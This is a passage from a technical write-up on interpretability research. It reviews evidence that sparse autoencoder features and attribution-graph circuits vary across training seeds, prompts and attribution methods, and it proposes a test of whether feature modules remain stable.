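An SAE's features also depend on the random seed used to initialize it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did.

The share of features with a match depends on the SAE's settings and on what counts as a match. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs for each setting on Pythia-70M and called a feature stable if both other SAEs had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. About 64% of features were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and only 3% at $k = 256$. With a stricter cosine threshold of 0.9 and $k = 32$, Li found matches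 for about 20% of features. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but Lim and colleagues' matches were mostly genuine, with a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of matched features.

Li also measured how much of the graph stays the same when the seed changes, by taking six pairs of SAEs trained from different starting points and rebuilding one seed's graph from the other's. One method matches each feature to at most one feature in the other seed. Another writes each feature's direction as a weighted sum of up to 32 directions from the other seed, and does the same for the encoder's weights. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than a graph with no edges.

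| Edges compared | Single-feature matching | Sparse combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Selected features in both seeds | 0.36 | 0.47 |

Most of the graph's content is therefore spread over different combinations of features in each seed. Only about 20% of the feature directions in the earlier layer had a single direction in the other seed close enough to represent them alone.

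The second row is closer to an ordinary attribution graph, which leaves out unselected features. When Li let the other seed's graph keep all its features, sparse combinations reconstructed 0.85 of the edges between the first seed's selected features, up from 0.47. Adding back the 10% of unselected features nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of this difference, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. So much of the disagreement between seeds comes from features that fall just above the cutoff in one SAE and just below it in the other.

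*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reaches a related conclusion from 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. Removing the features that rarely reappeared across SAEs had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable features. As a group, these unstable features occupied much the same subspace in every seed. The researchers suggest that each SAE represents a shared region of the activations with different axes.

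A shared subspace doesn't guarantee shared modules, because rotating the axes within it can merge separate modules, as happened in the two-number copying network. The shared subspace also had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, so even a random direction would have roughly 60% of its squared length in it. We can therefore infer little from this result about whether a module of ten or twenty features would reappear.

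### Consistency and specificity

Even with a fixed set of features, the important ones may differ from prompt to prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this on six tasks, including addition and science questions, with five language models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani took the 10% of units with the highest attributions as that prompt's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the units in at least half of the prompt circuits.

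The units came in two sizes, components and neurons. Components are attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the parts of the model that process each position separately). Neurons are the individual units within MLP blocks. A circuit is consistent if most of a prompt's circuit belongs to the task's circuit. It is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does.

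| Measure | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Overlap between two attribution methods | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The components were consistent but not specific, and the neurons were the opposite. The small number of components partly explains their result. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so a 10% circuit has 24 of them, and on average 20 to 24 of these were among the model's 26 MLP blocks. Two random sets of 22 of the 26 blocks would already have an overlap of about 0.73, measured as the number of shared units divided by the number in at least one of the sets, so circuits this coarse can hardly differ between tasks.

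SAE features behaved much like neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, on average, 17.3% of a prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 9.4% for neurons. Removing a task's own feature circuit eliminated 28.3% more of the task's original accuracy than removing other tasks' circuits did. For neurons, the difference was 29.7%.

In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with the right name. Removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own most important features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ between prompts. Keeping only the recurring features would therefore have removed the ones that determine the name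 from the graph.

The overlap between the two attribution methods is also low. EAP-IG uses integrated gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a unit's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt. RelP uses a linear approximation of the network similar to ADAG's. For components, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Two different tasks analysed with EAP-IG had an average overlap of 0.56, while the same task analysed with both methods had an overlap of only 0.23.

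### What follows for modules

None of these studies divided its graph into modules, so any conclusion about modules is an inference. If most important features differ between two prompts, modules found on one prompt will mostly contain features that are missing from the other's graph. Training the SAE with a new seed replaces many of the features, and a small change in the input can remove a feature near the cutoff, along with all its edges.

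Modules could also be more stable than their members. If B and C are in the same module, the swap in the example leaves the module's total coefficient at 3.0. Similarly, a supernode that contains several features for the same word could persist if one of them were lost. But enlarging modules to make them more stable may also make them less specific.

ADAG avoids some of these problems because its neurons don't depend on an SAE or a top-$k$ cutoff. But in Li and Subramani's tests, neurons were no more consistent across prompts than SAE features, so many pairs of neurons may share too few prompts for ADAG to estimate their similarity reliably.

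### A test of whether the modules survive

We can find out which of these possibilities holds by rebuilding the graph under different conditions, dividing it with the same settings each time, and comparing the modules. Pythia-70M is convenient for a first test because training SAEs for it takes little compute. Li's took about 21 hours on one GPU.

The comparison needs a baseline for ordinary sampling noise, which could be measured the way Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They drew 100 resampled datasets for each task, rebuilt the circuit each time and measured how much the circuits overlapped. They also reworded prompts and changed the attribution method. The circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes, and even exact measurements of a single component's effect varied widely between inputs of the same kind.

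Without such a baseline, an analyst may attribute a difference between circuits to the wrong cause. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares circuits for differently worded rating instructions. Two circuits built from separate halves of the same data overlapped by only 65% to 70%, and random circuits by less than 5%. In one case, circuits for different wordings overlapped by 74.9%, so rewording mattered no more than drawing new examples, although the 74.9% alone could look like a sizeable effect of wording.

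Larger changes to a prompt may require separate graphs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so pooling templates could produce modules that match none of those circuits. The test should therefore vary the examples, wording and template separately.

| What changes | Features in common | How to compare the modules |
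|---|---|---|
| Random seed of the Leiden algorithm | All | Adjusted Rand index |
| Examples, wording or template | Some | Adjusted Rand index on shared features, and the share of features in both graphs |
| Attribution method | Some | The same two measures |
| Training seed of the SAE | No exact matches | Similarity of the modules' contributions to the activations |

Repeating only the division into groups is too easy a test of reliability. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) clusters SAE features by graphs of the words around their activations. Ten runs of the clustering algorithm gave groupings of very similar quality, but the paper describes the results as artefacts of one sample of features, one layer and one collection of texts.

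The second and third rows need both measures because agreement on the shared features can hide how many features the graphs don't share. If two graphs have 100 features each and share 20, their modules could agree perfectly on those 20, but the other 160 features would each appear in only one graph and couldn't be compared. Reporting the most important features separately would also help. In attribution graphs for concepts such as toxicity, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) finds that the features that best predict the concept appear 6 to 21 times as often as random ones, although the rest of the graph varies between prompts.

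An earlier version of Birardi and Paulo's paper, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), comes close to this part of the test. It compares attribution graphs for five wordings of each question and reports that the features' activation patterns are highly consistent. It also checks whether a feature that appears in the graphs of two entities joins the same supernode in both. The proposed test would extend this check to modules found by a community detection algorithm and to different wordings of one question.

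Across SAE seeds, we can compare what the modules add to the activations instead of matching their features. On input $x$, module $M$ contributes

$$m_M(x) = \sum_{i \in M} z_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $z_i(x)$ is the coefficient of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. This vector has the same meaning in every seed, because it belongs to the model's own activation space. After subtracting each module's average contribution, we can calculate the cosine between two modules' contributions over many inputs and pair the most similar modules. Two modules could then match even if one seed uses a single feature where the other uses three. Random groups of the same sizes are an essential comparison, because large groups in both seeds will resemble each other simply by reconstructing much of the same activation.

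Last, we remove matched modules from the model and compare the effects on new prompts. We subtract $m_M(x)$ from the activations and run the remaining layers normally, which avoids the swaps in the next SAE and keeps the part of the activation that the first SAE leaves out. Removing matched modules should change the output in more similar ways than removing random groups with the same total attribution. It should also hurt performance on the task where we found them more than on unrelated tasks, since a module can be perfectly reproducible because the model uses it for every task.

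If the modules persist across new prompts but not new SAE seeds, they probably reflect how one SAE divides the activations. If they persist across both but change with the attribution method, we would need the ablation results to decide which method's modules to use.
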